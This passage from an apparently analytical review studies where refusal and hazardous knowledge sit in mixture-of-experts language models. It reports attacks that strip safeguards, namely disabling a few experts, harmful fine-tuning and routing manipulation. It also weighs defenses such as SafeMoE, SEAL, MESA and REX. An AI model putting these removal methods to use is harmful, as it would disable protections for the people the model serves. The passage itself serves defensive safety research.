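| Routing | A few experts have large routing differences in gpt-oss-20b and OLMoE | Mixtral's differences are spread out, and routing mostly follows topic |
| Causal | Disabling 12 experts removes 22 points of refusals in Qwen3-30B-A3B | Most refusals survive, and random experts carry a similar signal in OLMoE |
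| Update | Not measured | Not measured |

Broad routing is consistent with the results of disabling experts. A model could, like the imaginary model B, process harmful and harmless requests on the same topic with the same experts and still depend on a few of them to refuse. *SAFEx* chose its response-control experts by comparing plain requests with jailbreaks, so its results could hold even if harmful and harmless requests used the same experts.

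The results for Mixtral are harder to explain. In *SAFEx*, disabling 2 of its 256 experts reduced refusals from 70.8% to 51.2%, but Marbut and colleagues found no small group of experts in the same model that had distinctive routing and carried an unusually strong refusal signal. One possible explanation is that Mixtral's experts are large and each runs on a quarter of the tokens in its layer if use is even, so disabling a busy one could damage the model generally, including its ability to refuse. The two studies also selected experts in different ways, so the experts that mattered in one may not have stood out in the other.

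The studies also report different refusal rates for the unmodified Mixtral: 70.8% in *SAFEx*, 54% in Marbut and colleagues' test without a system prompt, and 24% and 34% in Siddiky's two runs. The gaps are presumably due to different prompts and different rules for what counts as a refusal. A 20-point fall in one study is therefore not directly comparable to a 20-point fall in another.

There is no direct comparison for the other models. Marbut and colleagues didn't test Qwen3-30B-A3B. *SAFEx* lists OLMoE among its models but omits it from the table of refusal rates after disabling experts.

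None of these studies measured update concentration. Comparing a finished assistant with its public base version wouldn't be enough to measure it, because the differences include everything else the model learned in fine-tuning, such as how to hold a conversation.

### Behaviors other than refusal

There is little evidence about where other aligned behaviors sit. The closest work concerns accuracy, and it rarely covers deception or flattery.

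Bai, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Leveraging the Expert Specialization of Context Faithfulness in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, looked for experts that help a model answer from a supplied document instead of from memory. They argue that load balancing makes usage counts a poor way to find such experts, because it forces the router to use all experts about equally. They therefore trained only the router on question-answering tasks, then counted how often it selected each expert.

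Tuning the router raised OLMoE's share of exactly correct answers from 28% to 76% on questions whose documents contradicted well-known facts. The experts already had most of the abilities the task required, but the original router didn't use them well. Some of the gain might come from learning the expected answer format, since the score required an exact match. But the tuned model also improved from 24% to 100% on a simpler test of the same ability.

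Bai and colleagues then disabled the preferred experts in the router-tuned models. The exact-match score fell by 73% in OLMoE and 44% in MiniCPM-MoE, and disabling the same number of originally preferred experts lowered it less. This is causal evidence of concentration, but router tuning partly created that concentration. The new router had learned to rely on those experts, so removing them was bound to lower the score. The original models might have used a broader set.

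Hu, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Awakening Dormant Experts*, tried to find experts that matter for facts even when the router gives them low scores. They took tokens that a model predicted poorly, disabled each active expert in turn, and shared its routing weight among the others. An expert's importance was the average increase in prediction loss:

impact of expert e = average of (loss without e − loss with e), over the poorly predicted tokens that used e

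They added a small bonus for impact to the router's scores and moved some of the computation to layers that seemed important for knowledge. Accuracy on three tests of factual knowledge rose by 3.1% on average, with the same total number of experts running. This suggests that, for facts too, the experts the router selects most often can differ from the ones the model depends on most. The result doesn't separate the effect of the bonus from the effect of moving computation between layers.

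A routing pattern that reliably accompanies false statements would be another possible sign of concentration. In *Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals*, Fonseca, Rodrigues and Romano (2026) tested a detector that combined routing and expert signals with signals from attention and hidden states. It scored 0.88 in OLMoE and 0.91 in Google's Gemma 4 26B-A4B at telling false answers from accurate ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But no single routing signal was strong in both models. The entropy of expert use, for example, scored 0.88 in Gemma and only 0.61 in OLMoE. These results are correlations, and the researchers didn't disable any experts to see whether the errors changed.

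Truthfulness can also change while routing stays mostly the same. In *RARE*, Zhang and colleagues changed models' hidden states only in directions that leave the router's scores unchanged. They also corrected the routing in selected later layers, where the change might otherwise have affected it. Average accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, rose from 41.0% to 58.6% across six models. But the experts received different inputs, so either a few of them or many could have produced the improvement.

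## Can safety training be made to land in chosen experts, or spread across many?

Developers can influence where safety training makes its changes by choosing which weights to train and by penalizing changes in routing. Some methods keep harmful requests going to the same experts during later fine-tuning. Others train only the shared experts, or try to spread safety over more of the routed ones. Researchers have also tried to confine dangerous knowledge to a few experts that a developer can delete. These methods make models behave more safely, but there is weaker evidence that they put the behavior where their designers intended.

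### Keeping harmful requests on the same route

Fine-tuning on a few hundred harmful examples can make a model stop refusing, and even ordinary data can weaken its refusals. This is a problem for companies that let customers fine-tune their models. Kim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Defending MoE LLMs Against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment*, propose that a change in routing is to blame in MoE models. On their account, an aligned model relies on certain experts to refuse, and fine-tuning then sends harmful requests to other experts. They define "safety routing drift" for a harmful instruction x as

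drift(x) = D(routing probabilities before fine-tuning ‖ routing probabilities after it)

where D is the KL divergence, measured at the last token of the instruction.

Kim and colleagues fine-tuned OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite on 5,500 ordinary instructions and, separately, on 5,000 dialogue summaries mixed with 500 harmful examples. They measured the drift and a harmfulness score, which is the percentage of harmful instructions that the models answered unsafely according to a classifier. Both rose during training and were strongly correlated. The ordinary instructions also caused drift and made the models more harmful, though less than the harmful examples did.

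Their defense, SafeMoE, penalizes the drift. Before fine-tuning, it records the model's routing probabilities on 100 harmful instructions. Once per pass through the fine-tuning data, it trains the model to reproduce those probabilities in every layer, without showing it any refusals. SafeMoE adds only about 2% to the training time. The table gives harmfulness scores for the summarization task, including those for a simpler defense that adds safe examples to the data.

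| Model | Before fine-tuning | Fine-tuned without a defense | Safe examples added | SafeMoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 0 | 62 | 46 | 5 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 3 | 49 | 11 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 0 | 70 | 25 | 1 |

The models learned to summarize almost as well with SafeMoE as without it. On a second task, writing database queries, SafeMoE reduced OLMoE's harmfulness score only from 64 to 17. Kim and colleagues also fine-tuned five larger models, including gpt-oss-20b and Llama 4 Scout, on 500 harmful examples. SafeMoE reduced their harmfulness scores from 67–84 to 2–8.

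### Does drift cause the harm?

The correlation alone is weak evidence that drift makes a model less safe, because it comes from successive checkpoints of the same training runs. Anything that grows steadily during training, such as the total change in the weights, would also correlate with harmfulness.

The penalty's success is better evidence because it comes from an intervention, but the penalty affected more than routing. In all the runs described so far, Kim and colleagues added LoRA's trainable matrices only to attention, so the weights of the routers and experts stayed fixed. Such a router changes its scores only if the hidden states it receives change. The drift therefore measured how far fine-tuning had moved the hidden states of harmful requests, and the penalty pulled them back.

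This is quite a tight constraint. Each of OLMoE's routers outputs 64 probabilities that add up to 1, so reproducing them exactly fixes 63 independent combinations of the 2,048 numbers in the hidden state. The penalty applies in all 16 layers. The model may have kept refusing because its hidden states still encoded the request as harmful, whichever experts processed it.

A direct test would force the fine-tuned model to use the experts it used before fine-tuning on harmful prompts, and change nothing else. If drift causes the harm, the model should start refusing again. Another control would penalize changes in 63 arbitrary combinations of the hidden state that have no role in choosing experts. If that worked equally well, preserving the routing would not be what keeps the model safe. Kim and colleagues report neither test.

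The SafeMoE paper repeats the experiment on OLMoE with every weight trainable, and the method reduced the harmfulness score from 58 to 2. The paper takes this as confirmation that routing is central, since the model stayed safe even though the experts were free to change. However, the penalty could still act on the hidden states, so either routing or hidden states could explain the result. Drift was largest in the later layers, and penalizing only the upper half of the model worked about as well as penalizing all of it. This finding also fits both explanations, because those layers may matter for the experts they use or because their hidden states represent harm more clearly.

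Stable routing also doesn't guarantee safety. *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?* (2026) cites work in which tuning selected experts changed their behavior but left the routing intact.

SafeMoE doesn't reduce a model's dependence on particular experts, and may increase it. After training with the penalty, the experts that ranked highest on harmful instructions had even higher routing probabilities than in the original model, so routing became more concentrated. Kim and colleagues suggest that these higher probabilities explain why Qwen1.5-MoE became slightly safer than before fine-tuning. If refusals depend on those experts, disabling them should do at least as much damage as in the original model.

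### Training only the shared experts

A shared expert runs on every token, so a jailbreak can't route a request around it. SEAL, a method from Meng and colleagues, therefore adds LoRA matrices to the shared experts and freezes everything else. The matrices amount to 0.06% to 0.25% of each model's parameters, and Meng and colleagues trained them by DPO on 41,251 pairs of safer and less safe answers.

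The table gives the share of harmful prompts that each model complied with, before and after SEAL. For the last column, Meng and colleagues fine-tuned both versions on 300 harmful examples before testing them.

| Model | Plain harmful requests | Jailbreaks | After harmful fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 27.5% → 15.6% | 66.4% → 57.5% | 86.9% → 74.3% |
| DeepSeekMoE 16B | 61.3% → 8.5% | 70.1% → 46.8% | 94.1% → 86.5% |
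| GLM-4.7-Flash | 20.7% → 2.4% | 53.6% → 33.8% | 77.8% → 48.9% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 5.8% → 1.1% | 31.9% → 24.0% | 53.2% → 47.1% |

Average accuracy on five tests of general ability fell by less than one percentage point in every model. SEAL works well on plain requests and moderately well on jailbreaks but, except in GLM-4.7-Flash, it protects poorly against later harmful fine-tuning. The always-active design may contribute to this weakness, because a shared expert learns from every token of the harmful data, just as it did from the safety data.

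A variant called SEAL++ penalizes changes that act on neurons that already seemed important for safety. After harmful fine-tuning, it did better than SEAL in Qwen3.5 (33.8% compliance) but worse in GLM-4.7-Flash (58.5%).

### Did SEAL move safety into the shared experts?

Meng and colleagues chose shared experts partly because they found safety-critical neurons there, though at a lower density than in routed experts. A neuron in this context is one hidden unit of an expert. For each neuron, they calculated Δ, its average activation on harmful prompts minus its average on harmless ones. They counted the neuron as safety-critical if

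(|Δ| − mean of |Δ|) / standard deviation of |Δ| > 2

with the mean and standard deviation taken over the neurons of the same expert. This makes the threshold relative. An expert whose neurons all respond weakly to harm can have as many neurons above its own threshold as one whose neurons respond strongly. The densities therefore can't show how much of the safety mechanism each kind of expert holds. The harmful and harmless prompts also came from different benchmarks, so some of these neurons may respond to the subject or style of a prompt.

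Disabling the neurons both before and after SEAL is a better test of whether the location of safety changed, though Meng and colleagues did this to measure how well the defense resists tampering. The table shows how many percentage points each intervention added to compliance with plain harmful requests.

| Model | Original, shared neurons disabled | Original, routed neurons disabled | SEAL, shared neurons disabled | SEAL, routed neurons disabled |
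|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | +4.9 | +11.9 | +4.1 | −0.8 |
| DeepSeekMoE 16B | −1.0 | +12.9 | +12.6 | +5.3 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | −6.4 | +27.3 | +0.5 | +23.1 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | −0.1 | +0.1 | 0.0 | +12.1 |

Before SEAL, DeepSeekMoE's refusals depended on the routed neurons and hardly at all on the shared ones, but afterward they depended more on the shared ones. This is causal evidence that choosing which weights to train can change which parts of a model a behavior depends on. Qwen1.5-MoE shifted in the same direction. After SEAL, disabling its routed neurons no longer made it less safe.

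The other two models didn't follow this pattern. GLM-4.7-Flash still relied heavily on its routed experts. In Qwen3.5, disabling routed neurons had almost no effect on the original model. After SEAL, it raised compliance from 1.1% to 13.2%, which is higher than in the original model under the same intervention. Meng and colleagues point out that Qwen3.5's shared expert is too small to make up for what the routed experts lose. They also suggest that training the shared expert changed the routing. SEAL freezes the router's weights, but a shared expert's output affects the hidden states that later routers receive.

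Some of these numbers are hard to interpret. In one case, the intervention made GLM-4.7-Flash comply less often, perhaps because incoherent answers don't count as compliance. A model also has many more routed neurons than shared ones, so comparing the same intervention before and after SEAL is fairer than comparing the two types of neurons.

Meng and colleagues also gave routed experts in Qwen1.5-MoE the same safety training. The comparison uses SEAL++ for the shared expert.

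| Experts trained | Compliance, plain harmful requests | Compliance, jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5% | 66.4% |
| Three routed | 22.2% | 66.0% |
| Ten routed | 18.8% | 63.7% |
| Shared only | 13.1% | 56.5% |
| Shared and three routed | 8.2% | 61.8% |

Training three routed experts changes roughly as many weights as training the shared expert, but it achieved much less, perhaps because each routed expert sees less of the data. Qwen1.5-MoE runs 4 of its 60 routed experts per token, so if they are used evenly, each learns from about 7% of the tokens, while the shared expert learns from all of them. Meng and colleagues did find that routed experts received a noticeably weaker training signal.

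The choice of routed experts may also have been poor. Meng and colleagues ranked them by a score averaged across layers. If they then trained the experts with the same numbers in every layer, the selection was close to arbitrary, because experts that share a number in different layers are unrelated.

### Spreading safety over more experts

*MESA* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the claim in *SAFEx* that safety depends on a few experts, and tries to assign safety to more of them. The goal is to choose experts that can learn to refuse with the least harm to the model's other skills.

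An expert that already runs often on harmful requests is easy to train but has little left to gain. Rarely used experts have more to gain but are harder to train, because the router would have to change a lot to send harmful requests to them. Sun and colleagues prove that, for an expert with routing probability p, the necessary change in the router's weights grows at least as fast as 1/√p. An expert with a probability of 0.1% would need about ten times the change of one with 10%.

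They also argue that changing rarely used experts damages other abilities more, as they found when they fine-tuned different groups of experts. Their theory gives only partial support for this. It limits the expected damage to

½ × (size of the weight change)² × p × Λ

where Λ measures how sharply the loss curves around the expert's current weights. For a given curvature, a lower p makes the damage smaller, not larger. The theory favors well-used experts only because Sun and colleagues assume that Λ rises faster than p falls.

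To combine these considerations, they rank experts by how often they run on a mixture of safety and general data. If f is an expert's percentile in this ranking, with 0 for the busiest, its cost is

C(f) = 1 / ((f + α)(100 − f)²)

With α set to 20 for DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the cost function is lowest at f = 20. Compared with that minimum, it is 1.3 times as high for the busiest expert, 1.5 times as high for an expert halfway down the ranking, and 23 times as high for one at f = 90.

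MESA then uses optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another at the least cost. It looks for a distribution π of safety work over the experts that minimizes

total cost of π + ε D(π‖P)

where P is how often each expert runs in the original model. The second term keeps π close to the existing pattern of use, and a larger ε keeps it closer. In effect, the method starts from each expert's actual use and reduces it according to the expert's cost. It trains the 15% of experts with the highest resulting values in DeepSeek-V2-Lite and the 10% with the highest in Qwen3-30B-A3B.

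MESA trains the router and experts together, whereas Liang and colleagues found that alternating between them worked better in their own method. On safety examples, the router's training target moves some routing probability toward the low-cost experts. On general examples, the target is the original routing.

Sun and colleagues trained on 30,000 examples, half about safety and half about general helpfulness. The table shows the share of safe answers on WildJailbreak (a set of jailbreaks) and accuracy on grade-school math.

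| What the training changes | DeepSeek-V2-Lite, safe answers | DeepSeek-V2-Lite, math | Qwen3-30B-A3B, safe answers | Qwen3-30B-A3B, math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 43% | 56% | 75% | 97% |
| All weights (ordinary SFT) | 78% | 16% | 95% | 66% |
| Experts chosen by the *SAFEx* method | 64% | 63% | 96% | 96% |
| All experts | 83% | 8% | 88% | 31% |
| MESA's experts only | 76% | 51% | 92% | 37% |
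| MESA's experts and the router, without routing targets | 83% | 61% | 92% | 49% |
| Full MESA | 91% | 66% | 98% | 96% |

Full MESA made both models safer with little or no loss in math accuracy, though Qwen3 lost about 6 points on a coding test and 5 on a hard science test. Choosing the right experts explains only part of this result. In Qwen3, training MESA's experts alone reduced math accuracy to 37%, and adding the routing targets raised it from 49% to 96%. Lee and colleagues similarly found that keeping Moonlight's router near its starting point protected the model's abilities. MESA's learning rate was five times that of ordinary SFT, which may also contribute to the gap between them.

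### Did MESA spread safety out?

The evidence that safety became less concentrated is weaker than the evidence that the models became safer. Sun and colleagues compared the experts that the original model used most on their mixed data with those the trained model used most on harmful prompts. The overlap shrank, which they interpret as decentralization. But the overlap would also shrink if the model moved its safety behavior from one small group of experts to another. Counting the experts that share the routing on harmful prompts would be more informative.

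Another test disabled the five or ten experts that ran most on safety prompts. In most cases, the model trained with MESA kept a higher share of safe answers than the original model or the one trained with *SAFEx*. A stricter test would find and disable the experts that matter most for safety after training, since MESA may have shifted safety behavior away from the ones that mattered before.

Results from an attack that directly manipulates the routing point to a different explanation. The attack succeeded on 15% of requests to the model trained with the *SAFEx* method, 23% after a form of reinforcement learning, and 0% after either MESA or ordinary SFT. Deliberately spreading safety across chosen experts therefore wasn't necessary to resist this attack, although ordinary SFT did far more harm to the model's math.

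MESA also leaves 90% of Qwen3's experts without safety training, although the roughly 600 it does train are many more than the 12 that *SAFEx* disabled. Because the method starts from existing use, it favors experts that were already used fairly often.

### Confining dangerous knowledge

Concentration is mostly a weakness for refusal, but it would be an advantage for something a developer wants to remove, such as detailed knowledge of dangerous biology. The developer could inspect the experts that hold the knowledge, switch them off to see what changes, and delete them before releasing the model.

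Cloud and colleagues introduced gradient routing in 2024 to control which parts of a network learn from which data. It requires labels on some of the training data. When the model trains on text labeled as hazardous, the method blocks the gradients outside a chosen part of the network, so only that part learns from the text. The developer can then remove that part.

Developers can instead filter hazardous text out of the training data, but the whole model can learn from any text the filter misses. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) tested a refined version of gradient routing that blocks the gradients of individual weights. Even unlabeled examples of the unwanted knowledge mostly changed the designated weights, probably because the part of the network that already encodes a subject contributes most to predicting text about it and therefore receives most of the gradient.

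*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) extends the idea to several removable modules. Across a range of model sizes, removing a module had nearly the same effect as training without the corresponding data. A developer can get the equivalent of many filtered models from one training run and could give different users access to different modules.

These methods have to be in place while the model first learns the material. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, adapt them to MoE models that have already finished pretraining. Their method, REX, adds eight new experts to each layer. These are copies of the experts for which

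share of hazardous tokens that use the expert − share of general tokens that use it

is largest. An expert that runs on 12% of hazardous tokens and 3% of general ones would therefore come before one that runs on 30% and 28%. REX also weakens the originals of these copies by scaling them down.

REX then trains the model on both kinds of text, with hazardous text changing only the new experts and general text changing only the old ones. During this training, the router can't send general text to the new experts. Additional penalties encourage the router to keep the two kinds of text apart when this restriction is lifted. Afterwards, the developer removes the new experts and applies an existing unlearning method, which scrambles the remaining model's hidden states on hazardous text.

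Jin and colleagues measured hazardous knowledge with multiple-choice questions, on which guessing scores 25%. The results below are for biology in Qwen3.5-35B-A3B.

| Version of the model | Hazardous biology | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2% | 82.4% |
| New experts removed | 62.9% | 78.6% |
| New experts removed, then unlearning | 32.4% | 77.2% |
| New experts put back after unlearning | 80.8% | 80.1% |

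Putting the new experts back restored nearly all of the model's accuracy, so they held most of what it needed to answer the questions. Jin and colleagues conclude that the knowledge is stored in these experts. But removing them before the unlearning step left accuracy at 62.9%, far above chance. REX seems to have copied much of the knowledge into the new experts without erasing it elsewhere. Attention and the shared experts were frozen during this training, so whatever they contributed remained.

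The new experts still mattered more than the old ones. In another model, Intern-S2, removing the new experts lowered the score from 79.4% to 64.3%, while removing the same number of randomly chosen old experts left it at 78.9% on average. This causal concentration was a deliberate result of training.

Most of the effect came from controlling the gradients. In Intern-S2, removing the new experts lowered the hazardous-knowledge score by 15.8 points with gradient blocking alone and by 15.1 points with the full method. The full method's final score was lower, at 64.3% compared with 68.4%, but only because its score was already lower before the removal.

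Routing also became more distinct. In the three models that Jin and colleagues tested, the new experts' share of routing weight on hazardous biology text rose from 17–27% to 65–76%. On general text, their share never went much above 20%. A developer who kept the new experts could therefore use their activity as a warning sign.

### What happens to the confined knowledge later

Unlearned knowledge often comes back when a developer continues training a model, even on unrelated data. To limit this, REX puts the new experts back during further fine-tuning and removes them again before release. The router sends text related to the unlearned knowledge to those experts, so they absorb most of what the model relearns.

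Jin and colleagues fine-tuned several versions of Qwen3.5 on 250 million tokens of instructions, from which they had removed the life-science material.

| Method | Hazardous biology before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning alone, best of nine methods | 44.1% | 78.3% |
| REX, fine-tuned without the new experts | 32.4% | 63.0% |
| REX, fine-tuned with the new experts, then removed | 32.4% | 42.8% |

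The best result requires the removed experts, which only the developer has. Someone who fine-tunes the released model is closer to the situation in the middle row, where the score rose by about 30 points. REX slowed the recovery compared with unlearning alone, but it didn't make the removal permanent. In Intern-S2, the score rose to 55.0% even with the new experts in place during fine-tuning.

Removing dangerous biology knowledge also removes some legitimate biology knowledge. In Intern-S2, applying only the unlearning step left accuracy on biology and health subjects at 85.8%, while REX reduced it to 68.2%. On other subjects, the two methods differed by one point. Cybersecurity was easier to separate from general knowledge, though math accuracy in Gemma 4 dropped from 71% to 54% before recovering with further fine-tuning.

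These experiments all concern knowledge. Confining a tendency such as flattery or deception would be harder, because the tendency can appear in any conversation and a developer would have to label the text that teaches it.

### Choosing a strategy

The best strategy depends partly on who controls the later training. SafeMoE suits a company that fine-tunes models for its customers, since the company can apply the penalty itself. It doesn't protect downloaded weights, because whoever fine-tunes them can leave the penalty out. SEAL and MESA change the model before release, so they can help against jailbreaks wherever the model runs. SEAL requires a reasonably large shared expert, which rules out OLMoE, Mixtral and gpt-oss. MESA works without one, but it needs general training data and careful control of the router to preserve the model's other skills.

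Concentrating refusal in a few experts makes it easier to monitor but also easier to remove, while spreading it across many makes both harder. Confining dangerous knowledge to a few experts avoids this trade-off because developers want to remove that knowledge, and a model without it has less need to refuse questions about it. A developer could therefore isolate the knowledge and spread refusal across many experts, but none of these studies tested that combination.

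The published results don't show which defense works best, because each study used different attacks and different definitions of a safe answer. DeepSeek-V2-Lite would be a good model for a direct comparison. It has shared experts, so SEAL could work on it, and researchers have already used it to test SafeMoE and MESA. Training it on the same safety data with each method, then disabling shared and routed experts in turn, would show whether the three methods leave refusal in different experts.

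## Do the router's training choices explain how concentrated safety is?

No one appears to have directly tested whether the router's training choices explain how concentrated safety is. A direct test would require pretraining models that differ only in load balancing, capacity limits, shared experts or expert size, giving them all the same safety training, and measuring which experts their refusals depend on. The evidence so far consists of one benchmark that covers parts of this experiment without connecting them, and comparisons between released models. Released models seem to differ in how much their refusals depend on a few experts, but these differences don't closely match how developers trained the routers.

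### The closest controlled study

*Bag of Tricks for Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (Qiu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) introduced MoE-Bench, which compares MoE designs on reasoning, efficiency and safety. (This is a different group from the Qiu and colleagues who studied balancing scope.) The team pretrained small models based on OLMoE and DeepSeekMoE, varying the number and size of experts, the shared expert and the balancing loss. Separately, they fine-tuned full-size versions of both models on LIMA, a small set of curated instructions and responses.

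MoE-Bench measured safety only in its fine-tuning experiments, which varied the router's learning rate and which parts of the model were frozen in each half of training. Automated classifiers scored how harmful the answers were. The paper didn't measure where safety is located in the model, or test whether pretraining design affects safety or its location.

Qiu, Shen and colleagues recommend training every weight at first, then freezing the router halfway through. In OLMoE, this produced the least harmful answers on two of three sets of prompts. On the third, which contained malicious requests, two schedules that began by freezing the experts did slightly better. However, the OLMoE figures appear to contain copying errors. The results for three router learning rates match those for three freezing schedules digit for digit, and one classifier's scores are identical for two different sets of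 prompts. In DeepSeekMoE, the choice of schedule made little difference to safety.

The pretraining experiments do provide some evidence about specialization. Qiu, Shen and colleagues measured it as the drop in accuracy when the router chose experts at random. The table gives this drop in percentage points for models trained with a balancing loss.

| Active experts, out of those in a layer | No shared expert | One active expert shared |
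|---|---|---|
| 2 of 8 | 6.0 | 5.3 |
| 4 of 16 | 5.1 | 5.8 |
| 8 of 32 | 5.6 | 5.2 |
| 16 of 64 | 4.9 | 5.1 |

The paper's abstract says shared experts reduce specialization, but both columns average 5.4. Smaller experts didn't clearly increase specialization either. The models scored about 25% to 27% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, so the results may not apply to models capable enough to learn when to refuse.

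### Four models and two ways of counting

*SAFEx* disabled between 2 and 12 experts in four released models, and refusals of harmful requests fell by about 20 points in each, which allows a rough comparison between architectures. The last column shows the number of disabled experts divided by the number that run on each token (MoE layers times k).

| Model | Experts disabled | Fall in refusals (points) | Share of all routed experts | Share of experts active per token |
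|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8×7B | 2 | 19.6 | 2 / 256 = 0.78% | 2 / 64 = 3.1% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 5 | 22.4 | 5 / 1,440 = 0.35% | 5 / 96 = 5.2% |
| DeepSeekMoE 16B | 5 | 20.8 | 5 / 1,728 = 0.29% | 5 / 162 = 3.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 12 | 22.0 | 12 / 6,144 = 0.20% | 12 / 384 = 3.1% |

The disabled set is a smaller share of all routed experts in models with more experts, which suggests that refusal is more concentrated in models with many small experts. The trend disappears when the set is measured as a share of active experts. Three models then have the same value, and Qwen1.5-MoE looks the least concentrated.

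The share of all experts is the right measure for deciding how much of the stored model to protect, monitor or restore from a backup. But it can fall for reasons unrelated to safety. If a developer doubled the number of experts and the new ones had nothing to do with refusal, the share would halve while the mechanism for refusing stayed the same.

The share of active experts is more relevant to how much of the model's computation depends on the disabled set. It is the fraction of expert runs that the set would account for if its members ran on every token. If the router used all experts evenly, that fraction would equal the share of all experts. *SAFEx* favored experts that run often, so the true fraction probably lies between the two shares. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the range is 0.2% to 3.1%, which is too wide to establish a trend.

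The size of each disabled set also depends on the selection method, which keeps every expert that passes its filters. *SAFEx* didn't look for the smallest set that would remove 20 points of refusals. Three of the 12 experts disabled in Qwen3 might account for the whole effect, in which case refusal would be much more concentrated than the table suggests.

Even with perfect measurements, comparing these four models couldn't isolate the router's effect. They come from three companies that used different pretraining data and safety training, and they range from 14 to 47 billion parameters. Mixtral's developers probably built it from a dense model, which may have made its experts unusually alike. The models also started with different refusal rates, so Mixtral's rate fell by the fewest percentage points even though it lost the largest fraction of its original refusals, at 28% compared with 24%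 for Qwen3.

*SAFEx* also compares the MoE model Qwen3-30B-A3B with the dense Qwen3-32B. Jailbreaks reduced refusals by 48.4 points in the MoE model and 27.8 points in the dense one. *SAFEx* attributes the gap to the MoE model's reliance on particular experts. But the dense model uses about ten times as many parameters on each token, which could also make it better at recognizing a disguised request.

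### Disabling equal shares of the routing

Siddiky, Zhu and Dong (2026), in *Frequency Is Not Sensitivity*, reduced the ambiguity about how to count. In each model, including OLMoE, they disabled sets of experts that received about 1% to 5% of the routing on harmful prompts. They chose the experts by estimated influence rather than by how often they ran. The table shows the results for the 5% sets.

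| Model | Experts disabled | Share of all routed experts | Refusals of 100 harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8×7B | 11 | 4.3% | 58 → 56 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 53 | 3.7% | 94 → 82 |
| DeepSeekMoE 16B | 35 | 2.0% | 82 → 59 |
| OLMoE | 21 | 2.1% | 34 → 9 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 57 | 0.9% | 94 → 74 |

This is better evidence of causal concentration than *SAFEx* provides, because Siddiky and colleagues also disabled random sets of experts. Disabling the chosen experts reduced refusals more than the random average in every model and at every budget. In DeepSeekMoE, for example, disabling the chosen set removed 23 refusals, while disabling random sets with the same share of routing removed fewer than 5 on average. None of the outputs were incoherent.

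Mixtral, which has only eight large experts per layer, lost the fewest refusals. That fits the prediction that large experts make safety less concentrated, but it could also be because the way Mixtral's developers built it made its experts alike. The other four models show no clear pattern. DeepSeekMoE and OLMoE lost similar numbers of refusals, although only DeepSeekMoE has shared experts. Qwen1.5-MoE has almost as many routed experts per layer as those two models but lost about half as many refusals. Qwen3 has twice as many routed experts per layer as DeepSeekMoE and OLMoE but lost slightly fewer refusals.

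These results also disagree with *SAFEx* about individual models. Disabling 11 experts in Mixtral removed 2 of 58 refusals, whereas *SAFEx* reported a drop of almost 20 points from disabling 2. In Qwen1.5-MoE, disabling 53 experts had about half the effect that *SAFEx* reported for 5. How researchers choose the experts and prompts seems to matter at least as much as which model they test, so a ranking of architectures from either study could easily change under another method.

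Siddiky and colleagues then looked for a link between routing concentration and causal concentration. For each model, they counted the experts needed to cover 90% of the routing. Harmful prompts needed fewer experts than benign ones in all five models, and the gap ranged from 2.0% of all experts in Mixtral to 7.3% in OLMoE. Models with larger gaps tended to lose a larger percentage of their refusals at their most damaging budget (rank correlation 0.90, p = 0.083).

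The number of refusals lost matches the gaps even more closely. It was 25 in OLMoE, 23 in DeepSeekMoE, 20 in Qwen3, 12 in Qwen1.5-MoE and 9 in Mixtral, which is exactly the order of the gaps, and the same statistical test would give a p-value of 0.017. But that p-value is less meaningful because this measure was chosen after seeing the results, and there are only five models. The gap may also have little to do with harm. The malicious prompts came from one dataset and the benign prompts from another, so the malicious ones might use fewer experts just because their wording is more uniform.

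### Does Qwen3 fit the theory?

If router training determines how concentrated safety is, safety should be most concentrated in Qwen3-30B-A3B of these models. Its developers balanced load over the global batch, which lets experts specialize by subject. It has 128 small experts per layer and no shared expert to handle processing common to all topics.

Qwen3's routing on individual prompts was very concentrated. Siddiky and colleagues used the entropy of each prompt's routing to calculate how many experts it effectively used. In Qwen3, a prompt's routing was equivalent to an even spread over about 35% of the experts in a layer, compared with around 60% in OLMoE and DeepSeekMoE, 75% in Qwen1.5-MoE and 90% in Mixtral. Prompt length can't explain Qwen3's low figure. Short prompts miss some experts by chance when each expert runs rarely, but with even use, an expert would run on 6.3% of tokens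 in Qwen3 and 6.7% in Qwen1.5-MoE, so chance alone would give the two models similar results.

However, Qwen3's routing was just as narrow on benign prompts, at 34.8% compared with 34.5% on malicious ones. Its concentration gap and loss of refusals were both in the middle of the group. OLMoE had the largest gap and the largest loss of refusals, even though its developers balanced load over micro-batches, which should work against specialization by subject.

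Qwen3's router may well have learned to use few experts on any one text, which global balancing allows, without learning to distinguish harmful requests from others. But one model isn't enough to refute the theory. OLMoE initially refused only 34 of the 100 requests, and weakly trained refusals may be easier to remove wherever they are in the model.

### A router setting that does separate the models

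The clearest difference between architectures involves a setting that people rarely discuss in connection with specialization. *SafeStart* (Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues, 2026) studied the common practice of speeding up MoE models by running fewer experts per token than in training. It kept about two-thirds of each token's experts and tested seven models with a jailbreak that tells the model not to refuse.

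| Model | Shared experts | Rescales weights to a fixed total | Change in harmful answers (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | Yes | No | +18.4 |
| OLMoE | No | No | +9.5 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Yes | No | +6.6 |
| Ling-lite-1.5 | Yes | Yes | +0.8 |
| gpt-oss-20b | No | Yes | −0.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | No | Yes | −4.2 |
| Moonlight | Yes | Yes | −5.3 |

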